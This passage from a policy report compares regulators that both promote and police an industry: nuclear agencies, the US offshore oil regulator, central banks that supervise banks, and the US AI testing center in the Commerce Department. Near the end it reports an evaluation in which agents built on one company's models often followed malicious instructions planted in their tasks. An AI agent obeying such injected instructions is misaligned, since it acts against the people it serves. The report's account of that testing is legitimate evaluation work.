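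The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the authority is attached to the environment ministry. The law generally bars its staff from returning to offices that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter rules on tsunamis and loss of power, and by the end of 2025 only 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

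Despite its independence, the authority has lost some of its powers. In 2023, parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to a law that the economy ministry administers. The authority still checks whether old reactors are safe, but the ministry decides how long they may run. One of the five commissioners voted against the authority's plan for working under the new arrangement.

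### Leasing, royalties and safety offshore

The Interior Department, by contrast, created the American offshore oil regulator by combining tasks that two agencies had handled badly. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management ran lease sales, and the Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties, the government's share of the oil's value. An independent commission found that poor collection and theft cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. The House Appropriations Committee blamed the division of work for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars." Interior Secretary James Watt responded by creating the Minerals Management Service.

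| Task | Before 1982 | 1982–2010 | After the split | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting revenue | Geological Survey | Minerals Management Service, revenue division | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Leasing the seabed | Bureau of Land Management | Minerals Management Service, offshore division | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
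| Regulating safety | Geological Survey | Minerals Management Service, offshore division | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |

On April 20, 2010, a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and several million barrels of oil escaped. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service to be split up, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions." If he was right, officials who wanted lease sales and royalties had a reason to go easy on drillers.

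Scandals made the diagnosis easy to believe. Interior's inspector general had found that revenue staff accepted meals, trips and other gifts from oil companies. Inspectors at an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had gone on hunting and fishing trips with companies they oversaw, though this stopped in 2007. President Obama called the relationship with the industry "cozy and sometimes corrupt." The presidential commission on the spill concluded in January 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety, but it also blamed bad management at BP and its contractors, and the regulator's shortage of money and expertise. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the blowout.

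### Carrigan's case against the official diagnosis

Carrigan studied the agency's whole history and disputes that its structure caused the disaster. His argument is strongest on revenue. The revenue and safety staffs worked for separate divisions, mostly in different states. In 2008, 56 percent of the agency's accounting and budget employees worked in Colorado, and 69 percent of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana. The divisions' computer systems were not fully linked. When a company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not tell the royalty staff, so the royalty staff could not promptly check whether the company had paid enough. An offshore division intent on raising revenue would presumably have passed on the corrected figures.

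The agency also had trouble collecting revenue, which one would not expect if revenue had come first. Between 1986 and 2009, the GAO devoted 34 reports mainly to the revenue division and seven to the offshore division. Congress responded to the revenue division's troubles by giving it more money. From 1983 to 1997, its staff grew by 48 percent, while the offshore division's budget fell by 38 percent after inflation and its safety program's budget by 24 percent.

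Carrigan takes these budgets as evidence that the two divisions competed rather than working together to maximize revenue. But the rivalry may have harmed safety. In his statistical analysis, each extra dollar for revenue work was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore division, until Congress let it keep some rental income. The data cover only 27 years and don't prove that one change caused the other, but they suggest that a second mission could weaken inspections by creating competition for funding, even if no inspector thought about royalties.

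The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss. The same division handled both, and its programs shared studies and staff. After the spill, some of its scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when they found environmental risks. The agency began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991 but left them voluntary until 2010. Carrigan accepts that the structure made a conflict possible and asks why the agency would have favored leasing over safety.

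He finds the answer in politics. Congress reduced royalties in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling, and in 2006 it told the agency to offer 8.3 million acres in the Gulf for lease, most of them previously off limits. Congress seriously examined offshore regulation in hearings 21 times in the agency's first 13 years but only once in the next 15. In early 2010, for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1984, more Americans said they would put economic growth ahead of the environment than the reverse. Weeks before the explosion, Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills."

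Spills had become rare. Offshore operations spilled about 380,000 barrels from 1965 to 1970 but only 10,000 from 1992 to 1997. Carrigan warns that such figures can hide the risk of an extreme accident, so they don't show that the agency was regulating well.

Carrigan doubts that a separate safety regulator would have behaved very differently under the same presidents, laws and budgets. That may be true of how much seabed the government leased, but a regulator with no lease sales to complete might still have required safety systems sooner. He also treats the shortage of critical hearings as a sign that the offshore division was doing its job when he discusses revenue, but as a sign that Congress had lost interest in safety when he discusses politics. If Congress wasn't paying attention, its silence is weak evidence of how well the division performed. The study gives good reason to doubt that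 royalties corrupted safety regulation, but leaves open whether leasing did.

### The separate safety bureau and the 2026 merger

The new safety bureau did not sell leases or collect royalties, yet auditors kept finding serious weaknesses. In 2016 the GAO reported that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before Deepwater Horizon and had made little progress in strengthening enforcement. In 2024 the GAO reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf had passed their deadlines for removal or permanent sealing, and that the bureau rarely forced companies to act. Splitting the old agency evidently did not give the new bureau the skills and determination the old one had lacked, though the audits can't show whether the old agency would have done worse.

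The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would recombine leasing and safety, and Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that two bureaus with overlapping staff and offices in the same cities had wasted money on duplicate managers and computer systems. It also attributes Deepwater Horizon mainly to company failures and says that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force. The new agency has nine months to settle its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement.

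Carrigan's work supports part of this reasoning. He predicted in 2012 that splitting the offshore division could bring back the coordination failures of the years before 1982. But the merger reunites leasing with safety, the combination in which he thought a conflict was more plausible, and keeps revenue separate, although he found little sign that including it had caused harm. Internal separation could reduce the danger if safety officials control their own budget and can stop a project without the leasing staff's consent. The two groups will still share a director, though, and the order also lists advancing the administration's "energy dominance" agenda as a reason for the merger.

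Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between development and safety. Their letter also questioned a proposal to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent while the new agency takes on seabed mining, according to E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the old system warned that the merger could weaken oversight. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the original split to the independent spill commission, but Salazar had ordered it months before the commission reported. The staff cuts may matter more than the merger, because auditors have often found the safety bureau too weak for its existing work.

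### Nuclear regulation since 2024

Nuclear regulation has moved in a similar direction. In July 2024, President Biden signed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission's new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes its job as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. This new mission is milder than a dual mandate because the NRC does not have to finance reactors, find customers for them or increase their number.

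President Trump went further in an executive order on May 23, 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides, and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC set aside in 1956, to the minimum the law allows. Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

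A second order that day told the Energy Department to approve privately built test reactors under its own authority, without an NRC license. Trump wanted at least three of the reactors to achieve a chain reaction by July 4, 2026, and the department chose 11 projects in August 2025. The NRC also had to create a faster approval route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. In January 2026, NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its safety rules for the program without public notice and removed hundreds of pages of requirements.

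The Energy Department has long approved reactors at its own laboratories, so it has relevant expertise, and a small test reactor can do less damage than a power plant. But the department also funds nuclear companies and wants them to succeed. The program revives the AEC's combination of promotion and safety approval on a smaller scale, and it repeats Strauss's mistake of announcing a date before the safety reviews were finished. The nuclear safety convention covers civil power plants on land, so it may not apply to test reactors. If the department began approving commercial plants this way, the United States would have trouble showing that it effectively separated promotion from safety approval.

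### The cost of not building

Supporters of these changes argue that a regulator responsible only for safety will be too cautious. The public blames it for an accident at a reactor it approved but not for pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor was delayed. Each extra requirement may reduce nuclear risk a little while making the country as a whole less safe.

Delaying a nuclear reactor could cause many deaths. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. On these figures, a one-year delay would cause nearly 200 deaths if coal replaced the reactor's output, about 22 if gas did, and close to zero if wind or solar did. The coal estimate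 comes largely from older research on European plants, so it may be too high for a modern plant with good pollution controls.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose after Japan shut its reactors, and that people used less heating as a result. They estimated that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the Fukushima accident did. However, courts, local governments and public opposition also kept reactors closed, so the new regulator's caution accounts for only part of the cold-weather deaths.

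This argument is weaker against the NRC, which did not have to reduce risk regardless of cost. The law requires "adequate protection," not zero risk. Beyond that level, the commission generally has to show that a new requirement for an existing plant is worth its cost. In 1986 it adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Supporters of the argument can reply that such goals don't stop reviewers from asking for more studies, especially when the NRC bills companies by the hour for its reviews.

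Slow licensing is only one reason for the shortage of new reactors. The NRC licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, but they entered service in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the expected cost. Construction problems caused most of the delay. Lax regulation can also reduce nuclear power in the long run, as happened in Japan, where an accident at one plant led to the closure of all the others. AEC officials understood in the 1950s that an accident could set the industry back by years, but they considered new reactors more urgent.

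Legislators can address the harm from not building reactors without asking the safety regulator to promote them. They can tax pollution from coal, subsidize nuclear plants through another department, or tell the regulator how much a safety measure may cost for each life it saves. The ADVANCE Act did none of these for reactor licensing. It left the NRC to decide which limits on nuclear power are unnecessary, and that decision depends on how much risk the public should accept in exchange for more electricity.

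## Whether a central bank should also supervise banks

Governments have split and recombined bank regulators too, and economists have much more data on the results than for reactors or oil wells. The main dispute is whether the central bank, which sets interest rates, should also supervise banks.

Monetary policy means managing interest rates and the supply of money, mainly to keep inflation low and steady. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive, people and companies spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Bank supervision means checking that individual banks can absorb losses and repay their depositors. Supervisors examine a bank's books, rate its condition, and can order it to raise money from its owners or stop risky lending.

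Central banks also act as lenders of last resort, lending in a crisis to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. The traditional rule is to lend only to solvent banks, whose assets are worth more than their debts.

### When higher rates would sink a bank

Suppose inflation is 6 percent, and a central bank wants to raise interest rates from 2 to 4 percent to bring it down. One of the banks it supervises has $100 billion in assets, half in ten-year bonds that pay 2 percent and half in adjustable-rate loans. The bank owes its depositors $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital, the owners' stake. If new ten-year bonds pay 4 percent, the old ones lose about 16 percent of their value, or $8.1 billion, and the bank is insolvent.

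The central bank could raise rates anyway and close the bank or make its owners put in more money. It could stop at 3 percent, which would cost the bank only about $4.3 billion but let inflation last longer. Economists call this financial dominance. Or it could raise rates to 4 percent and, as supervisor, overlook the losses in the hope that the bonds recover, which is called forbearance.

The conflict differs from the one at the FAA. A central bank has no mandate to make banking grow, and supervisors often restrain banks' growth to keep them safe. The danger is also reversed, since concern for the safety of banks may weaken the fight against inflation. But financial dominance and forbearance both help weak banks, so the industry still gains when a central bank that supervises it is lenient.

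The Federal Reserve faced a version of this problem in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which it supervised, had bought long-term bonds that lost value as the Fed raised rates by 4.5 percentage points in less than a year. The bank failed on March 10. The Fed set up an emergency lending program two days later but continued to fight inflation, raising rates again on March 22. But Fed officials said supervisors had been slow to identify the bank's problems and act on them, Banking Dive reported.

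### The case for separation

Supporters of separation want the central bank to fight inflation without worrying about its reputation as a supervisor, and a separate agency to supervise banks without considering interest rates. Whelan (2012) argues in *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?* that low rates during a banking crisis don't prove a conflict of interest. Weak banks lend less, which slows the economy and lowers inflation, so even a central bank with no supervisory duties may have good reason to cut rates.

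Whelan also quotes Alan Blinder's view that an apparent conflict might be "the rational balancing of two competing objectives," which a single agency could do best. That answers the worry about efficiency better than the worry about legitimacy. If legislators haven't said how much inflation to accept to save a bank, unelected officials will decide, and Tucker objects to that.

Supervision can also damage a central bank's reputation. The public notices when a bank fails but not when a supervisor prevents a failure, and people who lose faith in the central bank as a supervisor might stop believing its promises about inflation. But Whelan knows of no central bank that lost credibility on inflation purely because of bad supervision. The Fed's serious failures before the 2008 crisis had no noticeable effect on how much inflation people expected.

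Others worry about how much power supervision gives a central bank. Skinner (2024), in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that the Fed's supervisors can steer credit, shape financial markets and set the pace of financial innovation, largely free of political control. Skinner also argues that the reasons for protecting interest rate decisions from politicians don't justify protecting supervision in the same way.

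Supporters of independent supervision reply that politicians put off closing insolvent banks because taxpayers would be angry about the cost, and the delay increases the cost. Supervision may also make a central bank more vulnerable to political pressure. Calomiris (2019) argues that the Fed has given up some of its independence as a regulator to protect its control of monetary policy. If so, giving a central bank supervision as a second job gives politicians something to bargain over.

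### The case for combination

Emergency lending is the most practical reason to combine the two jobs. Money and Banking's *Why the central bank should be a leading supervisor* argues that a central bank may have only minutes to decide whether a bank is solvent, so it can't depend on another agency that might withhold information. Whelan cites the economist Anil Kashyap, who told Congress in 2010 that without a supervisory role the Fed would make hasty, uninformed decisions. Kashyap's example was the $85 billion the Fed lent to AIG in 2008.

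But AIG was an insurance company, so the Fed would not have learned much about it from supervising banks. Putting the central bank and the bank supervisor in one institution doesn't guarantee good information either. Whelan criticizes the European Central Bank (ECB) for allowing emergency loans to Anglo Irish Bank, which had a solvency problem of unknown size. Ireland's bank supervisor had been part of the same organization as its central bank since 2003, though with a good deal of autonomy.

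Combining the two roles may also improve coordination. Suppose a supervisor makes banks hold more capital to cool a housing boom. Banks lend less, the economy slows, and a separate central bank cuts interest rates, which restarts the boom. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites a model in which such uncoordinated policies reduce people's welfare by 6 percent, though similar models find smaller losses. Outcomes in the model are also better when each goal has its own tool, so a central bank that takes on supervision should not have to rely on interest rates for both goals.

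Broadbent (2018), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts in *Monetary and Macroprudential Policies* that these conflicts arise often. Broadbent argues that a boom usually raises both lending and inflation, so both policies should tighten. Interest rates are also a weak tool for making banks safer. Broadbent cites an estimate that if British rates had been a percentage point higher from 2005, banks' balance sheets would have been only 3 percent smaller by 2008, while the country would have lost 3.5 percent of its output.

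### Whether supervisors' secrets improve forecasts

American bank examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, and a 5 means they think the bank will probably fail. In *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999) tested whether these ratings could help the Fed set interest rates. All three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which had a stake in the answer.

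They compared forecasts of inflation and unemployment by the Fed's staff and three commercial forecasters with what happened. The forecasters made larger errors when banks rated 5 held more of the banking system's assets. When that share was one percentage point higher, unemployment a year later was over a quarter of a point higher than predicted, and inflation was 1.33 points lower. Published figures on banks' health did not explain this pattern, so the confidential ratings seemed to contain information that those figures lacked.

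The Fed's policymakers apparently used that information. Peek and colleagues examined votes on interest rates from 1968 to 1994, though bank ratings were available only from 1978. They estimated that as the share of assets in banks rated 5 rose from 0.3 to 1.9 percent, a policymaker's chance of voting to raise rates fell from nearly 40 percent to under 10 percent. The chance of voting to cut them rose from under 5 percent to 23 percent.

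Miller, Feldman and colleagues (2003) later found less favorable results in *Are Banking Supervisory Data Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, which tested whether the ratings would have improved predictions for periods not used to fit the forecasting model. Inflation forecasts did not improve, and unemployment forecasts improved somewhat in certain periods. By Ioannidou's account of this research, the ratings improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points and would have brought interest rates only 0.04 to 0.12 points closer to the ideal.

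Peek and colleagues took the votes as a sign of good policy, because weak banks meant that inflation forecasts were too high. But policymakers who wanted to protect weak banks, a case of financial dominance, would also have voted for lower rates. That explanation becomes more plausible if the ratings don't help predict inflation.

The Fed might also get the same information by asking another agency for its ratings instead of supervising banks itself. Peek and colleagues suspect that the ratings would lose some of their meaning. They found that a rating of 4 at one of the 50 largest banks carried some of the same information about future inflation as a 5 elsewhere, perhaps because supervisors hesitated to give big banks the worst grade. The Fed could miss that if it saw only the ratings.

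However, most of the Fed staff who wrote its forecasts were not allowed to see the ratings either, even though the information reached the Fed's policymakers. This case and the separate revenue and safety staffs at the offshore oil regulator both show that putting two jobs in one agency doesn't by itself make people share what they know.

### Whether the Fed goes easier on banks when it raises rates

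The United States is a good place to look for a conflict of interest because three federal agencies supervise banks, but only one of them, the Fed, also sets interest rates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. The Fed supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that haven't.

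*Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?* (Ioannidou, 2003) examines 1,013 formal orders and agreements that the Fed and two other agencies used to make troubled banks fix their problems between 1990 and 1998. The study controlled for each bank's size and financial health and for the state of the economy. A one-percentage-point rise in the Fed's interest rate, from 5.56 to 6.56 percent, made the Fed about 22 percent less likely to take action against a troubled bank. The same rise had almost no effect on the other two agencies.

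One possible reason is that the Fed was compensating for the extra pressure that higher rates put on banks. Ioannidou considered whether the Fed was instead reacting to recessions and booms, but economic growth and unemployment affected all three agencies similarly. The banks the Fed supervised also did not seem unusually exposed to changes in interest rates. The result held for all but one of the other measures of monetary policy.

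This is the best direct evidence that monetary policy can distort supervision, and it shows forbearance rather than financial dominance. But 86 percent of the actions came in 1990–1993, during a severe banking crisis when interest rates mostly fell, so the study largely describes one institution's behavior in an unusual period. Ioannidou also declines to conclude that the jobs should be separated, because the benefits of shared information might outweigh the harm.

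### Comparing countries

*Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1995) surveyed 104 bank failures in 24 economies. Economies whose central banks supervised banks had fewer failures on average. Fewer failures may not mean better supervision, because a supervisor can prevent failures by rescuing banks that ought to close. The survey also relied on simple averages across very different countries.

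They looked closely at who paid for bank rescues. In an earlier paper, *Institutional Separation between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, Schoenmaker had argued that whoever pays should supervise. Governments were increasingly using taxpayers' money for rescues, which favored moving supervision to a government agency. But the two economists doubted that supervision could be completely separated from the central bank, since usually only the central bank could provide money immediately. The crisis that began in 2007 strengthened this doubt, because banks suddenly needed far larger emergency loans than in the past.

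Early studies found lower inflation in countries where the central bank did not supervise banks. Robert Heller, who did some of this research, saw that independence might explain the result, if independent central banks were better at controlling inflation and also happened not to supervise. Carmine Di Noia and Giorgio Di Giorgio (1999) adjusted for independence and still found lower inflation in countries that separated the two jobs.

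Newer studies with more data reach a different conclusion. Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima, in *Central banks as bank supervisors*, examined 25 rich countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that separating the two jobs had no significant effect on inflation, after accounting for worldwide economic shocks and policies such as inflation targets. Ampudia and colleagues looked at up to 97 countries and found no evidence that combining the jobs lowered growth or pushed inflation further from its target.

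Ampudia and colleagues also checked how often lending booms ended in a banking crisis. Each observation in the table is one country in one year that followed a boom.

| Who supervised banks | Observations after a boom | Observations with a crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 173 | 24 | 14% |
| Another agency | 112 | 26 | 23% |

If these observations were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. But one long boom in one country can count as several observations, so the evidence is weaker than that. The ECB published the paper and supervises banks itself, so it has a stake in the finding. Ampudia and colleagues warn that their results on growth and inflation change with the statistical method and don't establish causes. They also cite a 2017 study by Rutkowski and Schnabel, which suggests that giving supervision to central banks may raise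 inflation without making banks much safer.

Countries choose their own arrangements, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Goldmann (2018), in *United in Diversity?*, notes that countries whose treasuries rescued banks, such as Germany, tended to create separate supervisors, while those that relied on central bank loans tended to combine the jobs. A difference in crises between the two groups could therefore come from how they rescue banks. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by following countries that switched arrangements, but Gabriel and colleagues found that 17 of their 25 countries never did.

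Countries that move bank supervision into or out of the central bank often make other changes around the same time. In May 1997, the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and announced two weeks later that it would take away the Bank's role in supervising banks. If inflation stayed low afterward, the Bank's independence in setting rates is a more likely reason than its loss of supervision, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

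### The Bank of England loses supervision and gets it back

The collapse of two banks, BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995, had damaged the Bank of England's reputation as a supervisor. Financial companies were also combining banking with insurance and investment, which made a single regulator for all of them attractive. The government created the Financial Services Authority (FSA) as that regulator and left the Bank of England with monetary policy and emergency lending.

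The arrangement failed its first big test in September 2007. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and it could no longer get that funding. The FSA had the supervisory information, the Bank of England could lend, and the Treasury could guarantee deposits. Whelan blames poor coordination among the three for slow decisions that ended in a run, with customers lining up to withdraw their savings.

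Northern Rock's failure weakens the argument about reputation, because critics blamed the Bank of England for lending too late even though it had not supervised Northern Rock for years. The failure doesn't fully show that a central bank should also supervise banks, since the FSA's poor supervision was also a problem and the Bank of England might have done no better.

Parliament abolished the FSA and returned the supervision of banks' safety to the Bank of England in April 2013. It gave consumer protection to a separate body, the Financial Conduct Authority. Within the Bank of England, three committees now divide the work:

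- The Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates.
- The Financial Policy Committee guards against risks to the financial system as a whole, for example by limiting risky mortgages.
- The Prudential Regulation Committee oversees the safety of individual banks and insurers.

The governor chairs all three, but each also has its own outside experts. The design is close to the separate boards that Tucker recommends.

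Broadbent defends the division between the first two committees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurement. Anyone can check inflation every month, but nobody can directly observe the risk of a financial crisis. Suppose better rules have cut the chance of serious trouble from 8 percent a year to 4 percent. An observer who still believes it is 8 percent, and who learns only from whether trouble occurs, would probably take over 100 years to lower the estimate even to 6 percent. In practice, people can also look at banks' capital and stress test results, but a single committee responsible for both goals might still neglect the one on which its success is harder to see.

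The committees can still coordinate. Parliament gave the Financial Policy Committee a secondary duty to consider the economy. In 2013, the Monetary Policy Committee promised not to raise interest rates until unemployment fell below 7 percent. It said the promise would lapse if the Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability and that its own tools could not contain the threat.

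The system faced a sharper conflict in September 2022. The price of British government bonds fell so fast that pension funds had to sell them, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral, even though it was raising interest rates to bring down inflation and buying bonds normally works against that. The Bank kept the program temporary, gave financial stability as the reason, and raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points in November. It could keep raising rates to fight inflation because it had a separate tool, bond purchases, for helping the pension funds.

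### Where the European Central Bank's separation leaks

In 2012, European leaders decided to have the European Central Bank (ECB) supervise the euro area's largest banks. National governments had just spent heavily on rescuing banks in countries such as Spain, partly because national supervisors had missed or tolerated the banks' problems. The ECB took over in November 2014. Germany feared that supervision would conflict with monetary policy and insisted on strict separation between the two, which Article 25 of the founding regulation requires.

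*Faraway or close?* (Angeloni, 2017) describes how the ECB separates supervision from monetary policy. The ECB employed about 900 people in its supervisory departments, none of whom worked on monetary policy, and housed them 2.5 kilometers from its headquarters. They reported to a Supervisory Board that prepares decisions about banks.

But the European treaties allow only the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, to make final decisions for the ECB. Lawmakers therefore let the Supervisory Board's drafts take effect automatically unless the Governing Council objects within ten working days. The Governing Council can reject a draft but cannot rewrite it, and it holds separate meetings for its two roles. A mediation panel exists for disputes, but nobody had used it by early 2017. The two bodies may have agreed, or supervisors may have avoided proposing anything the Governing Council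 would reject.

The separation is also incomplete in less formal ways. The Executive Board, which runs the ECB from day to day, controls staffing and administration for both sides. The two sides also share lawyers, computer systems and personnel offices, and the European Court of Auditors questioned whether this endangered their separation. Angeloni, who sat on the Supervisory Board, thought the concern exaggerated because these services don't decide policy. But legal advice can affect what supervisors feel able to do, so sharing lawyers seems a bigger risk than sharing computers.

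Goldmann doubts that the law could keep monetary policy and supervision apart even if the staffs never met. Monetary policy works through banks, so the Governing Council may consider their health when it sets interest rates, and supervisors may consider how their decisions affect lending. Goldmann thinks European lawmakers promised a separation that the law can't guarantee, and that the ECB therefore needs more democratic control. Angeloni accepts that full independence for the supervisors would require a change to the treaties, but warns that supervisors moved out of the ECB could lose the treaties' strong protection from political pressure.

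### The American debate in 2026

The United States still divides bank supervision among the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC (Conversable Economist, *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement?*, July 2026). The Fed also supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies that own most large banks. Congress expanded the Fed's powers after the 2008 crisis, but the Fed's critics now want to reduce them.

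Some proposals to reduce the Fed's role in bank supervision rest on the classic argument about conflicting goals. The Cato Institute's *Reforming the Fed* (2025) argues that the Fed's wish to protect the banks it oversees could distort its emergency lending, and proposes moving its regulatory powers to the OCC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called in September 2025 for the OCC and the FDIC to lead supervision, leaving the Fed to concentrate on monetary policy, emergency lending and the financial system as a whole.

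In February 2025, President Trump had already issued an executive order that increased White House control over independent agencies but exempted the Fed's monetary policy. The exemption did not cover the Fed's supervision and regulation of banks. This distinction is similar to Skinner's, but the order did not move any staff or powers to another agency.

Moving supervision to the OCC would remove the conflict with setting interest rates but could create others. The OCC is part of the Treasury Department, and the president can dismiss its head, so supervisors would be closer to politicians who might want to protect particular banks. The OCC is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and it loses those fees when a bank switches to a state charter. The Fed would still have to lend in emergencies and would need another agency's information to do it.

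A different group of critics thinks the Fed is too lenient. Aaron Klein and a coauthor named Connell, in Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, compared the three agencies' enforcement actions under successive leaders. Banking Dive reported these totals from their study:

| Agency | Earlier actions | Later actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 81 | 42 | −48% |
| FDIC | 168 | 126 | −25% |
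| OCC | 91 | 95 | +4% |

The Fed's enforcement has fallen by more than 58 percent since Daniel Tarullo's tenure as its head of supervision, which ended in 2017. That is a larger drop than at the FDIC or the OCC, even though the Fed lost only 16 percent of the institutions it supervised, compared with 31 percent for the FDIC and 36 percent for the OCC. A shrinking number of banks therefore doesn't explain why the Fed's enforcement fell the most.

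The views of the Fed's leaders are a simpler explanation for its leniency than a wish to protect banks from higher interest rates, which Ioannidou's finding might suggest. The interest-rate explanation doesn't fit the timing well, since the Fed cut rates almost to zero in 2020 and kept them there for two years. Randal Quarles, who took charge of supervision in 2017, wanted a lighter approach, and so does Michelle Bowman, who took over in 2025 and announced plans that October to cut the Fed's supervisory staff in Washington by about 30 percent. A new agency under leaders with the same views could be just as lenient.

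## AI bodies and proposals that combine promotion with oversight

No government has yet created an AGI authority, but several have put AI testing or regulation inside departments that also promote AI. A few people have proposed bodies that would build the technology as well as control it.

### The testing center in the Commerce Department

The US government's AI testing center has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted. In 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence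 Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center's mission changed along with its name in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Protecting an industry from foreign rules is a form of promotion, so the center has something close to a dual mandate, though it comes from a cabinet secretary and not from a law.

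The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has no legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market, so publishing its findings was one of the few ways it had to pressure a company.

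In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts are consistent but come mostly from anonymous sources.

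### What else Commerce does for the AI industry

Since 1903 the law has required the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" American trade and industry. A July 2025 executive order added an AI export program. The secretary invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications, and the government supports the best offers with loans and diplomacy. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the aim as exporting the country's full technology stack, "from chips to models to standards."

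The department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology. The secretary is thus responsible for promoting American AI abroad, deciding which parts of it can't be exported, and testing whether it is safe.

One of the center's own studies shows how these jobs can mix. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI "dominates." The finding may well be correct, and buyers would want to know it. But a department that promotes American AI has a reason to publicize tests in which foreign models do badly and to withhold tests in which American models do. The later halt in publishing doesn't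 prove that the department withheld such tests, since staff turnover or a White House order could also explain it.

### Political control and conflicting goals

Critics of the center's present position in government have two concerns that are easy to confuse. They fear political control, meaning that the White House will alter or suppress the center's findings. They also fear that conflicting goals will make a department with products to sell lenient, even if nobody interferes.

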